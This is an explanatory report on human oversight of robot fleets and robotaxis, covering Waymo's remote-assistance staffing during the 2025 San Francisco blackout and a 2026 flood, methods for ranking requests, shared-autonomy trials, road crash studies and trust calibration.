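The numbers of people and robots in the example come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The company reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time as of 17 February 2026, or one agent for about 43 cars. The 70 include the Event Response Team, which handles collisions and emergency services, so fewer agents are free for routine questions.

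Waymo's fan-out could be higher or lower than 43, depending on how often its cars request help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars do so, and all seven refused to answer. Waymo's other figures do give an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy agents work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, so agents can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride, including minor jobs such as checking whether a car is clean.

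A commentary on the website Human Progress compares this with China, where it says regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened. It argues that Waymo's cars must be handling the vast majority of situations alone. That is reasonable for an ordinary day, but it doesn't show how the cars and agents would cope if hundreds of cars needed help at once. Waymo plans its staffing from projected mileage and from request rates by city and time of day, according to its letter to Senator Markey, but records of those requests contain few citywide emergencies.

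### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars that stopped abruptly at the dark signals. Some stood in the middle of intersections, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may first send a remote agent a request to confirm that it should go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. A backlog formed, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park,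 and brought them back to its depots in waves.

A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing about the events on 2 March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said the cars handled the early stages without many problems, but requests increased towards evening until slow responses left some cars stationary at intersections. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, however, told the supervisors that problems with the cars began almost immediately.

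The most widely quoted figure, 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, also comes from the hearing, where Supervisor Bilal Mahmood cited data that Waymo had given the California Public Utilities Commission. Wang (2026) explains in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the figure counts stops of at least two minutes. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., which works out to about two such stops per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of the hearing refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably because the agency mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

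According to the Transportation Authority, people had to move at least 63 cars by hand, and first responders dealt with at least two of them directly. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, adds that six Waymo cars blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square.

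City staff had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also made it slower to answer the hotline. City staff who could have told the company which car was blocking an ambulance therefore had to wait too.

### Why 70 agents were not enough

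The published figures don't fully explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer, and each answer had taken two minutes, as in the invented example, the work would have taken about 230 hours. Between noon and 11 p.m., 70 agents provide 770 hours, and Waymo says its real exchanges last only seconds. The comparison is rough because 70 is the staffing figure for the following February, the agents were also serving other cities, and a single crossing may have led to several requests. Even so, the total number of dark signals was probably not enough to overwhelm the staff. Either the requests were heavily concentrated in a few hours, or many took far longer than usual to resolve.

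Soon after the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* offered several explanations, which he labelled speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the agents suggested. The company might also have had poor systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests once they exceeded the staff's capacity, a weakness he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Delays can then grow well beyond what the shortage of people alone would cause.

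Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an operator answers a blocked car before the car ahead of it, the blocked car still can't move and may have to send another request later. This would help explain how a manageable number of requests could turn into a long backlog.

There is also some support for the lost connections: CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the local 5G network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. In its own account, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention a network failure. More agents would help if there were too few people to handle the requests, but not if the cars had lost their connection.

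Waymo has released little that would settle the question. At a January meeting with state regulators, its representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, calling them trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company later supplied the data on stoppages, but at the March hearing it still declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many agents it had for each car in operation.

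### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change reduces the number of questions its cars send to agents. It now gives the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. At the hearing, Jain said the company could send instructions to the whole fleet, so that cars facing dark signals in a regional outage would not need to contact an agent. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had introduced a form of triage for operational problems and given more training to the people who answer the emergency hotline.

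Waymo has been less clear about staffing. Mahmood said that the company needed a larger workforce that could expand in an emergency, and mentioned its commitments to hire more people. Waymo declined to say when its capacity would increase. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants a federal requirement for backup remote operations during a catastrophic failure. In the invented example, the backup would have to be 80 people who are not needed on a normal day but can start work within minutes.

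A company can also avoid a backlog by withdrawing some robots before a surge. At the tripled request rate, 70 people could keep up with 1,400 robots, so the company would have to withdraw the other 1,600. The company would need some warning, and the robots would have to be able to leave the road without help.

### The flood of November 2026

A storm on 18 November 2026 tested some of these measures. Waymo had watched the forecast, reduced the number of cars in service beforehand and stayed in touch with emergency agencies, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo suspended service throughout the Bay Area shortly after 11 a.m.

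At least five Waymo cars still got stuck on flooded streets, according to the mayor, Daniel Lurie. One stopped at a flooded intersection with a passenger inside, and Waymo's staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely into the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes another car that stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it.

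Five cars got stuck during the flood, far fewer than the 60 or more that people moved by hand during the blackout. The smaller fleet and the early suspension probably helped, but the two events are hard to compare because the flood affected only some streets. News coverage doesn't make clear whether requests backed up this time, so the flood is weak evidence about whether Waymo's new triage works. The half-hour rescue suggests that freeing a single car can take a long time even when few others are stuck. An interaction time of 30 minutes instead of seconds would greatly reduce the fan-out if many cars needed the same help.

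The instructions for power cuts didn't help in the flood, because a car can cross a dark intersection fairly safely by treating it as a four-way stop, but no similar rule makes deep water safe. Waymo had already had trouble with cars that kept going when they should have stopped. In April, an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles followed, and that Waymo promised to limit access to areas where flash floods could occur.

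Waymo was more cautious before the next storm, suspending its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The company said that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads". Suspending service avoids the queue but leaves riders without a service. It works for storms because they can be forecast, but nobody forecast the substation fire. After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which also comes without warning.

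More agents would not always have helped. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 because they had run out of charge. Someone has to tow or charge such a car, so the number of recovery crews can limit fleet size as much as the number of agents can.

### Ranking requests across a fleet

ARMADA, the robot-arm system described earlier, assigns the oldest request to the next free operator. This rule treats all requests equally, but using it for self-driving cars could endanger people, because a car blocking an ambulance would wait behind safely parked cars whose requests came earlier.

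Suppose 5% of requests in the invented surge are urgent. If staff always answer those first, the urgent requests occupy only seven or eight people, and each is answered almost at once instead of after 69 minutes. Fewer people are left for the other 95%, so a new non-urgent request waits about 77 minutes. The backlog after an hour is still 2,400 requests, because ranking requests doesn't change how many the staff can answer.

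*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque et al., 2022) extends the same group's ThriftyDAgger to fleets of robots. It computes a priority for every robot at each step and assigns the available people to the robots with the highest priorities. The main version bases priority on whether a robot has violated a constraint, how uncertain its policy is and how likely it is to fail. In tests on simulated fleets of 100 robots, the rule for assigning people greatly affected how much the fleet gained from people's time.

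*Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin et al., 2024) extends this approach by choosing a group of robots to help instead of scoring each one separately. Two robots with the same problem would produce almost the same training data, so the method gives less weight to helping the second. It also accounts for unreliable connections between people and robots.

Both methods use human help partly to collect training data, which is a different aim from keeping streets clear. If a hundred cars are stuck at traffic lights that have lost power, a policy will learn little new after the first few, but someone still has to get all of them moving. When the aim is to keep streets clear, a robot's priority should depend mainly on what it is blocking and who could get hurt.

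The robot often doesn't have that information. A car can report that it has stopped in a traffic lane but may not detect that the ambulance three vehicles back is carrying a patient. City dispatchers would know, which is another reason the jammed hotline mattered so much. The scores also share the weaknesses of the detectors they are based on. A robot that is confidently doing the wrong thing gets a low priority, and scoring each car separately would miss the problem Smith described, where one car has to move before the others can.

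### The limits of asking less

Changing the rule for when robots request help can be more effective than ranking their requests, because it shortens the queue for every robot. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. In its letter to Markey, Waymo explains that a car may send a request even when it can confidently proceed, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. So many of the requests were probably unnecessary.

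It is hard to know which requests the robots should drop. In the example, they would have to drop 2,400 of their 4,500 hourly requests to stay within the capacity of 70 people. If robots acting alone made a mistake in one out of every 500 of those cases, they would make about five mistakes an hour that a person might have prevented. This could still be better than leaving more than a thousand robots standing in traffic. To make that judgement for real cars, an outsider would need to know how often an agent's answer changes what the car does, and how often the change is right. Markey asked Waymo for the share of requests in which human input changed the car's plan, but the company didn't give a number. Asking a person doesn't always prevent a mistake, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin shows.

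A bad instruction to the whole fleet can also lead hundreds of cars to make the same mistake on the same evening, whereas an agent who misjudges an intersection in a separate answer affects only one car. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where "Treat dark signals as four-way stops" is the wrong rule. Under that rule, a car that failed to recognise the officer would no longer have a reason to check with anyone. Waymo could keep the confirmation request for intersections where the car detects a person in the road, but the number of such intersections is likely to grow as a blackout continues.

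## Does human oversight make learned robots safer?

Waymo's cars now send fewer confirmation requests at dark traffic signals. Whether this makes the streets safer depends on how much harm the confirmations were preventing, which the company's published figures don't show.

The most convincing evidence would come from running the same robot on the same tasks with and without the safeguard, assigned at random, and counting injuries, collisions and breakages in each group. To find out whether a person makes a robot safer, researchers have to compare the person and robot working together against the robot working alone. Many trials instead compare the pair with the person working alone, which tests whether the robot helps the person.

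Harm is also rare, so a trial that measures it has to be very large. If a robot breaks something in one run in 1,000 and oversight halves that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If oversight instead cut failed tasks from 14% to 7%, about 300 runs in each group would be enough. Laboratories therefore mostly measure success. Evidence about harm comes mainly from roads, where vehicles cover many millions of miles but nobody assigns the safeguard at random.

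### Laboratory trials

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) reports an early trial that included both control groups. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A learned controller, the "copilot", received the craft's position, speed and tilt but not the position of the flags, so it had to infer the landing site from the player's key presses. It followed the player's commands except when their long-term value was low.

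Every player landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. The players and copilot together landed more often than the copilot alone, but they also crashed more often. If safety is measured only by crashes, adding a person to the learned controller made the craft less safe.

The same paper's tests with simulated pilots show that crashes alone are a misleading measure here. One pilot was slow to change its actions, and another sometimes pressed the wrong key.

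| Who flew | Landed at the site | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Slow pilot alone | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| Slow pilot with copilot | 28.7% | 18.6% |
| Error-prone pilot alone | 15.0% | 70.0% |
| Error-prone pilot with copilot | 24.0% | 16.0% |

Harm has to be compared with the work done, because a robot can look safe by not attempting its task. The copilot alone neither crashed nor reached the landing site in about 82% of its attempts, because it had no information about where the site was. But it crashed six times for every successful landing. The slow pilot crashed five times per landing when flying alone and about 0.65 times with the copilot.

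Reddy and colleagues also asked four people to land a real drone on a pad with its camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair. The copilot had the pad's position but no information about which object the person wanted. The drone followed the person's command exactly while they pressed a key, and the copilot flew when they let go. In the terms used here, this is traded control. People tended to turn the camera towards the object and then leave the landing to the copilot.

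As in the game, the team succeeded more often than either the person or the copilot alone, and its crash rate was between theirs. However, a "crash" meant landing off the pad or leaving the flight area, so the crash rate doesn't measure damage. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal.

People may add errors of their own. Reddy's blog post *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (2018) quotes a review of the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots. The reviewers called operator errors "the biggest enemy of robot stability and performance" in the contest and noted that people make mistakes under pressure, especially without realistic practice.

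Later trials have reported that people perform much better with assistance than without it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 people tried to land a drone on one of nine platforms where depth was hard to judge. They succeeded 51.4% of the time alone and 98.2% with a learned assistant, and their assisted flights were also shorter and quicker.

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) tested BRACE, a newer form of blended control, in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*. BRACE estimates the probability of each goal from the person's movements, as Dragan and Srinivasa's method does. A neural network then sets the blending weight from all those probabilities and the nearby obstacles, instead of from a single best guess. The two parts train together, so the goal estimates improve in ways that help the steering.

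Twelve people used a game controller to move a cursor past obstacles to a target. Each tried five conditions, which produced 4,320 recorded trials. IDA, one of the rival methods, replaces the person's action only when it estimates that the alternative is better.

| Condition | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| Person sets the weight | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| Reddy and colleagues' method | 89.8% | 5.6 s |
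| IDA | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

This trial doesn't show what the person contributed, because none of the five conditions had the controller steering by itself. In a separate test that comes closer to showing this, Farhadi and colleagues weakened the robot's controller, for instance by delaying its reactions, and compared its success alone with its success when BRACE blended its output with a user's commands.

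| Robot's controller | Alone | With BRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 100% | 98.2% |
| Short planning horizon | 82.4% | 94.1% |
| Delayed | 73.6% | 92.8% |
| Randomly disturbed | 63.1% | 90.5% |

Adding the user's commands lowered the perfect controller's success rate by 1.8 percentage points and raised the worst one's by 27.4. If this carries over to real robots, a human partner is most useful while the policy is poor and could become a slight hindrance once it is very good. These figures measure only success. The paper's collision figures come from a simulated arm that had to put a cube in the right bin. The arm averaged 0.22 collisions with BRACE, 0.41 with Reddy and colleagues' method and 0.58 with IDA. That comparison had no unassisted group, so it doesn't show whether any of the three methods made the arm safer than no assistance.

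A trial with 12 participants is about typical for the field. Hagenow and colleagues surveyed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 41 had fewer than two participants, usually because they reported an informal demonstration or no user study, and the rest had a median of ten. The most common measure was a questionnaire about workload. Other common measures were tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time. The survey's list of common measures doesn't include collisions or injuries, and it gives no count for each measure, so it doesn't show how many trials recorded any harm.

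Even a trial that recorded harm would provide little evidence about safety with only ten participants. If each completed 30 runs and nobody got hurt, the true injury rate could still be as high as about one in 100 runs.

### A detector and an operator on a real robot

None of the detector studies described earlier paired a failure detector with a human operator on a real robot and compared the harm with and without them, though several tested part of this arrangement. Liu and colleagues ran ReAP on a real robot but didn't act on its alarms. Shangguan and colleagues' tray-carrying arm responded to alarms by braking automatically, without a person. In ARMADA, a detector did call people to help real arms, but Yu and colleagues compared it with another way of collecting corrections, and measured task success and how often people intervened. The *RESCUE* study measured the downsides of acting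 on alarms only in simulation, and its responses were automatic.

Researchers could test directly whether oversight makes robots safer, without much robot time, if they used a harmless substitute for injury. For example, they could have an arm carry open cups of water and count the spills. They would randomly assign each run to one of three conditions: the policy alone, the policy with an operator who watches throughout, or the policy with an operator who does other work until an anomaly detector alerts them. If the policy alone spilled water in 14% of runs and adding the detector and operator halved that rate, about 300 runs per condition would probably be enough to show the difference. At two minutes per run, including cleanup, the trial would take 30 hours of robot time.

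The researchers would also have to count the good runs that the operator spoiled and the time that false alarms took. The condition with a watching operator separates the detector's contribution from the person's. If the watching operator prevented as many spills, the detector would save the operator's attention without adding safety.

### Cars that a driver supervises

Road studies have far more exposure than laboratory trials, but their comparison groups are weaker. The table summarises the main road studies. The mileages for the Nissans and BMWs are calculated from the published crash counts and rates, and include driving on every type of road.

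| Vehicles | Exposure | Comparison group | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogues with partial automation | About 820 million miles | Rogues with crash-avoidance features only | Headlights and owners' driving habits |
| BMWs with partial automation | About 920 million miles | BMWs with lane-departure prevention only | Owners' driving habits |
| Driverless Waymo cars | About 50 million miles | Human drivers in the same areas, about 222 billion miles | Differences in crash reporting, roads and vehicles |

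Partial automation steers the car and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US car insurers, compared police-reported crashes in 17 states for Nissans and BMWs of the same model with and without partial automation. Both groups had features that intervene briefly in an emergency, such as automatic emergency braking. The early partial automation systems in these cars were not necessarily learned policies, but their drivers had the same supervisory job.

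The study comes fairly close to comparing the same car with and without automation, but it doesn't test the effect of oversight because every partly automated car had a supervising driver. It can show whether a driver with automation is safer than a driver with ordinary safety features, but not how many crashes the automation would have had without supervision.

On highways, Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than those with emergency braking alone, and 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with lane-departure prevention alone. Cicchino repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers rarely use the system. The differences were larger there, at 43% for rear-end crashes and 31% for lane departures. If the automation had prevented the highway crashes, the differences should have been smaller on these slower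 roads.

Something else about the cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference. Headlights are one candidate, because the gap in lane-departure crashes on highways was larger in the dark. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with the automated system were more likely to have the better headlights on offer, which cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%. Headlights are less likely to explain the difference in rear-end crashes, since the car in front has tail lights. People who paid extra for the system may also have driven more carefully.

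Cicchino found that BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes, but the uncertainty ranged from 32% fewer to 17% more. The study recorded whether a car had the system, not whether the driver had switched it on, which makes any effect hard to detect. In one field test that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers used a similar system for only 8 to 20% of their highway miles on average.

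Suppose that drivers use a system for 20% of their miles, and that it halves the risk of a crash while it is on. If the risk per mile is otherwise the same, cars with the system would have only 10% fewer crashes. If the system instead raised the risk by half while it was on, they would have 10% more crashes. The BMW figures are compatible with either result, so they are weak evidence that supervised automation makes no difference.

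Insurance records don't show a clear benefit either. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, studied the same models using data from insurers that cover 85% of US private passenger vehicles. It compared claims per insured year on all types of road, so minor bumps in car parks made up much of the data. Rogues with emergency braking and a collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than those without, and BMWs with these features had 13% fewer. Adding partial automation brought no clear further reduction.

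In the BMW data, cars that had adaptive cruise control as well, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, had 25% fewer such claims. Cicchino found that those cars also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar, so the difference is not good evidence that cruise control reduced claims.

Road type can distort safety comparisons even more. Cicchino reports that interstate highways carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, so other roads had about three times as many crashes per mile. A system that people use mainly on highways will therefore look much safer than average driving even if it does nothing. Tesla has published crash rates for its cars with and without its Autopilot system engaged. When the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted the figures for highway driving, the two rates came closer together.

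These cars are now old, and newer systems may perform differently. But Jessica Jermakian, who heads vehicle research at IIHS, told Motor1 in *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute still saw no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Its president, David Harkey, sounded more hopeful in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), saying such systems can have a safety benefit. Neither interview includes new crash rates for partial automation.

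The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. Cicchino found that it was associated with about half as many rear-end crashes on highways, in line with earlier studies of several manufacturers. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* describes a more recent HLDI comparison of safety feature packages on Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that emergency braking alone was associated with 13% fewer property damage claims. With emergency braking, the software oversees the person and acts without waiting for anyone to respond to an alarm. Its success supports automatic safeguards but doesn't show that a person can provide the same protection for a robot.

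### Driverless robotaxis

In the most recent robotaxi comparison, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The hardest part of the comparison was deciding which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. So the researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024, about 22% met or might have met that standard. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports 64 such crashes for driverless Waymo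 cars, or about 1.3 per million miles.

With only 64 crashes, chance alone could move the 68% figure to anywhere between roughly 60% and 75%. The results for individual cities are even less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. ConsumerAffairs also reports 81% fewer injury crashes overall. There isn't enough data yet to tell whether the cars prevent deaths, because 50 million miles of ordinary driving would cause only about half a death on average at the 2025 national rate, which Axios gives as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

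Other differences between the groups could push the result either way. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes go unreported to the police. Some of those would have met the researchers' standard, so human drivers may be worse than the comparison suggests. But the human average also covers roads, hours and weather in which Waymo's cars may have driven little, and it includes old cars and drunk drivers, so a fleet of new cars with sober drivers would be a harder test.

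Crash rates also leave out some of the harm that robotaxis cause, such as delaying an ambulance without hitting anything. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians or got in the way of emergency crews. In Austin, city leaders said the cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting. Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

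### What remote assistance contributes

The low crash rate in the study of Waymo's driverless cars doesn't show whether remote assistance made them safer, although such rates are sometimes taken as evidence that it does. The study compared cars that had remote assistance available with human drivers. Separating the contribution of the remote agents from that of the software would require a comparison with similar cars that had no assistance.

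A crash rate 68% below that of human drivers doesn't show whether the agents made the cars safer. They may have prevented some crashes by guiding cars through situations the software couldn't interpret. They may also have made almost no difference, since a car has to brake for a cyclist long before a remote agent could reply. They could even have caused a few crashes through mistakes like that of the agent in Michigan, who sent a car past a school bus after the car had already stopped for it. The agents' main contribution could also be to get stuck cars moving, which helps when a car is blocking an ambulance but hardly affects the crash rate.

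Waymo could investigate this without taking assistance away from any passenger. Its cars often form a plan before an agent replies, so engineers could record that plan, simulate the car following it, and compare the result with what happened after the agent's answer. They would need to include cases where the answer made things worse. The simulation would have to predict how other drivers would react, so its results would be less certain than those of a real trial.

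### Robotaxis with a safety monitor

Cars with a human supervisor on board are the closest road equivalent to a robot with an attentive overseer. Of Waymo's 89 crashes that met the police-reporting standard, 25 must have happened with a human driver in the car. Teoh and colleagues calculated a crash rate only for driverless operation and warn that their results apply to nothing else. They also attributed 50 crashes to Cruise and 10 to Zoox. ConsumerAffairs reports that only Waymo volunteered its mileage, so these counts can't show whether Cruise's or Zoox's cars are safe.

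Even if mileage were known for both groups, comparing the crash rates of supervised and driverless robotaxis would probably mislead. Companies tend to keep a person in the car where the software is new or the streets are unfamiliar, and to remove them once the cars drive well. Supervised cars could therefore crash more often than driverless ones even if every supervisor prevented many crashes.

A fair comparison would need the same software on the same streets, with and without monitors. The best opportunity comes when a company removes its monitors from part of a fleet. If it chose the cars at random and published the miles and crashes for both groups, outsiders could estimate the monitors' effect on crashes. Current federal rules don't make this easy. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* argues that the present data collection system isn't good enough to monitor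 a large expansion continuously.

### Why counts of interventions mislead

How often a person steps in depends on how cautious the operator is as well as on how good the policy is. Interventions are far more common than crashes, so they provide more data, but a falling count does not necessarily mean that the policy has improved. The invented figures below are for two robots that each attempt 1,000 runs, Robot A with a relaxed operator and Robot B with a nervous one.

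| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail without help | 100 | 20 |
| Failing runs in which the operator steps in | 50 | 19 |
| Good runs in which the operator steps in | 9 | 78 |
| Total interventions | 59 | 97 |
| Failures that the operator misses | 50 | 1 |

Anyone who saw only the totals would choose Robot A, although its policy is five times as likely to fail and its operator misses half the failures. Robot B's count would drop sharply if its operator became less cautious, even if the robot stayed the same. A company that rewarded operators for low counts would give them a reason to wait longer before stepping in, which would improve the figures but make the robot more dangerous.

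When the robot initiates takeovers, the number of takeovers depends on its rule for requesting help, such as ThriftyDAgger's budget. For example, Waymo's new instructions for power cuts should reduce the number of requests whether or not its cars have become better at crossing dark intersections.

Interventions are also hard to judge because once a person takes the controls, nobody sees what the robot would have done by itself. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could find out by restarting a simulation from the same moment, which isn't possible on a real street. Companies that record enough sensor data can replay the scene in software and sort the interventions into those that prevented a collision, those that only saved time and those that achieved nothing. The number of collision-preventing interventions per mile driven, reported for each software version, would be much more informative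 than the total number of interventions, which the companies that answered Senator Markey withheld.

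## Do these designs lead people to trust robots the right amount?

How often an operator steps in depends partly on how much they trust the robot. In the example of the two robots, the one that failed less often had the operator who trusted it less.

Liking, trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Liking a robot means preferring it to the alternatives, and researchers measure it by asking people to rank or vote. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the robot will do the job, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement on a five- or seven-point scale. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the robot act or looking away from it, so researchers can measure it from joystick logs and gaze recordings. A person can trust a robot and still prefer to steer, or rely on a robot they distrust because they can't do the task alone.

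Trust in a robot is calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is in the situation at hand. A questionnaire alone can't measure calibration, because the answers have to be compared with how often the robot was right. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a standard reference on the subject, is subtitled "Designing for appropriate reliance", rather than maximal reliance.

Trusting a robot more helps only when the robot is reliable. In the *RESCUE* simulations, policies were far less reliable in altered scenes than in familiar ones. If a new display made operators trust the robot more in both, they would monitor the familiar scenes with less effort but miss more failures in the altered ones.

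Matching the robot's average reliability isn't enough either. Suppose a robot proposes 100 movements, 90 of them right, and two operators each accept 90.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right movements accepted | 81 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong movements accepted | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Operator A accepts correct and incorrect movements equally often, so only Operator B's reliance depends on whether the robot is correct. Similarly, when half of all alarms are real, people who respond to half of them may not be responding to the real ones.

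### A robot that felt quicker than it was

Song and colleagues tested Assistron, which lets a VLA make the large movements and asks the person to guide each grasp or release. Seventeen able-bodied novices used a robot to rearrange objects on a table to match a picture. They had to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and stand a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups. Each person tried Assistron, a plain joystick, and the VLA alone with spoken commands, with a limit of seven minutes per run.

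| | Joystick | Assistron | VLA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 305.9 s | 324.5 s | Ran out of time |
| Subtasks completed | 96.3% | 91.3% | 13.7% |

People rated Assistron higher than the joystick on speed, ease of use, low workload and willingness to use it again. They rated it lower on trust and on an item labelled "wanted". In an earlier study by the same group, people used that item to rate whether the robot did what they wanted.

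The lower trust may have been an accurate judgement, though Song and colleagues treat it as a trade-off for easier control. People completed the most subtasks with the joystick, and the VLA alone, which got the lowest ratings, completed by far the fewest. With 17 people, the five-point gap between the joystick and Assistron could be chance, but the trust ratings at least follow the same order as the completion results.

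People overestimated Assistron's speed relative to the joystick, rating it as quicker even though it took about 19 seconds longer. A likely reason is that they spent only about 183 seconds speaking or steering with Assistron, compared with 306 seconds steering with the joystick. A questionnaire covering only speed and ease would have made Assistron look better than it was.

The right amount of trust may also differ between people. People who were slower with the joystick tended to save more time with Assistron, with a correlation of 0.76. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who had one unusually slow joystick run would also appear to save a lot of time. Even if joystick and Assistron times were unrelated and had equal spread, the correlation between joystick time and time saved would be about 0.71.

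### Feeling safe and being safe

*Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of driving a virtual robot past obstacles to a target. The first was direct control with four arrow keys. The second combined Javdani and colleagues' hindsight planner with a force field around each obstacle. The third was Trajectron, which predicts several paths the person might want, weighs them against the latest key press and rules out those that would hit something. Twenty-six novices drove 20 trials with each method, in random order.

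| | Direct control | Planner with force field | Trajectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 94.6% | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| Collided | 5.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Ran out of commands | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Votes for favourite method | 6 | 1 | 19 |

The planner with the force field had only about two more collisions than direct control over about 520 trials per method, but people felt significantly less safe with it. They described its help as "too aggressive" and couldn't anticipate what it would do. In narrow passages, the force field made the robot bounce from side to side. When the robot passed through one possible target on the way to another, the planner sometimes wrongly identified the nearer one as the goal and held the robot there.

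Song and colleagues conclude that feeling safe is not directly related to being safe. This conclusion fits the collision rates, but those don't count near misses. A driver who can't predict a robot also has good reason to doubt that they could correct it in time. Some of the unease might have faded with practice, since three participants said the method took longer to master.

Trajectron had the opposite problem. It had no collisions, but the paper reports no significant gain in felt safety over direct control. Drivers had little evidence that it was safer. With direct control's collision risk of 5.4% per trial, a driver would expect about one collision in 20 trials, and about a third of drivers would have none, so the two would have looked equally safe to them. The more reliable a robot is, the longer a person has to use it before they can judge its reliability from their own experience.

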